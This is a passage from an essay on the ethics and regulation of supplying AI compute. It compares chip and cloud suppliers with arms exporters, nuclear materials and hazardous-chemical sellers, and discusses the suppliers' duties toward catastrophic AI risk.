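Companies are easier to supervise than states. Thales worried about breaching its customers' sovereignty. An AI lab in California isn't sovereign, so a compute provider can ask to see its incident reports without causing a diplomatic crisis, although the request may annoy the lab.

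### Benefits to everyone else

Arms can benefit people outside the sale, as when one country's air defences discourage an attack on its neighbours, but the benefits of compute spread much more widely. Huang told Patel that researchers were using Nvidia's chips for molecular dynamics and seismic processing long before the current AI boom. A supplier that refused every customer who might do something dangerous would delay much useful work.

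The many legitimate uses of AI compute weaken the case for refusing whole categories of customer, and they give a supplier reason to choose the narrowest measure that works, such as withholding machines for one training run. They don't excuse supplying a harmful run.

The benefits and dangers of compute also fall on the same people to an unusual degree. Villagers under an air strike gain nothing from the sale of the bombs, whereas someone killed in an AI catastrophe might first have received a better cancer drug from the same lab. This makes the risk somewhat less unfair. But people who would rather wait longer for the drug and live with less danger cannot choose that, because neither the lab nor its supplier needs their consent.

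### A danger to the seller as well

Managers of arms factories seldom live near the people their bombs kill. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would kill chip executives and their families too, so one might expect them to be careful without outside pressure.

Self-interest gives AI suppliers little reason to be careful. If a supplier with 100,000 employees adds one in 10,000 to the chance that everyone dies, it causes 800,000 expected deaths, only 10 of them among its own staff. A company that cared only about its staff would ignore the other 799,990. Its managers may also think the danger is negligible, as Huang does for the years before 2030.

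A supplier's own exposure to a risk doesn't entitle it to impose that risk on others. A drunk driver may die in the crash too, but other people on the road have just as much reason to complain. Shared exposure therefore doesn't weaken the supplier's duty, though it makes the duty easier to explain to a board of directors.

When Britain sells jets to a country at war, the buyer's interests and its enemy's are opposed. But China and the United States would both suffer if either country's labs lost control of a powerful AI system, so Huang's proposal that their researchers talk to each other is most promising for preventing such accidents. It is much less promising as a way to stop a government from using AI for surveillance or war, because one side may gain from what the other fears.

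### Nuclear materials and hazardous chemicals as models

Patel's comparison with enriched uranium is better than Amodei's with finished bombs, because uranium has peaceful uses and only some of its buyers are a concern. It also suggests a control suited to exports, modeled on international safeguards, in which inspectors measure the nuclear material at a plant and later check that none is missing. A government could do the same with accelerators.

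Unlike AI chips, uranium comes in grades suited to different uses. Most reactors run on fuel with less than 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb normally needs about 90%, so a seller can supply reactor fuel without supplying bomb material. The same H200 chip can serve both harmless and dangerous uses. Physics also sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as programmers improve their methods. Huang told Patel that better computer science could still make algorithms ten times as efficient. If he is right, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would let through models that would once have needed 10²⁷.

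For the domestic sale, nuclear power is a more useful comparison than nuclear material. An electricity company can't run a reactor until a regulator has examined its safety, but a frontier lab's supplier has no such public judgement to rely on. The main treaties on nuclear accidents also make the plant's operator liable to the victims and generally shield the companies that supplied it. Governments wanted victims to know whom to sue and suppliers to be willing to sell. An AI supplier that wanted this protection would have to accept the rest of the nuclear model, including a regulator that could stop its customer from operating.

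In everyday trade, hazardous chemicals resemble AI compute more closely than arms do. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, however ordinary its other uses. Judging by purpose is also sensible for accelerators going to a rival state. But chemicals can kill by accident too. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal. A careful chlorine supplier will therefore want to know about even an honest customer's tanks, alarms and training before the first delivery.

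A cloud provider could ask a lab similar questions, which would suit the domestic sale better than those on an arms exporter's form, but the provider would have more trouble judging the answers. Engineers know what chlorine does and how far a leak is likely to spread, so they can say how thick a tank should be. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence what would contain a model that is still being trained.
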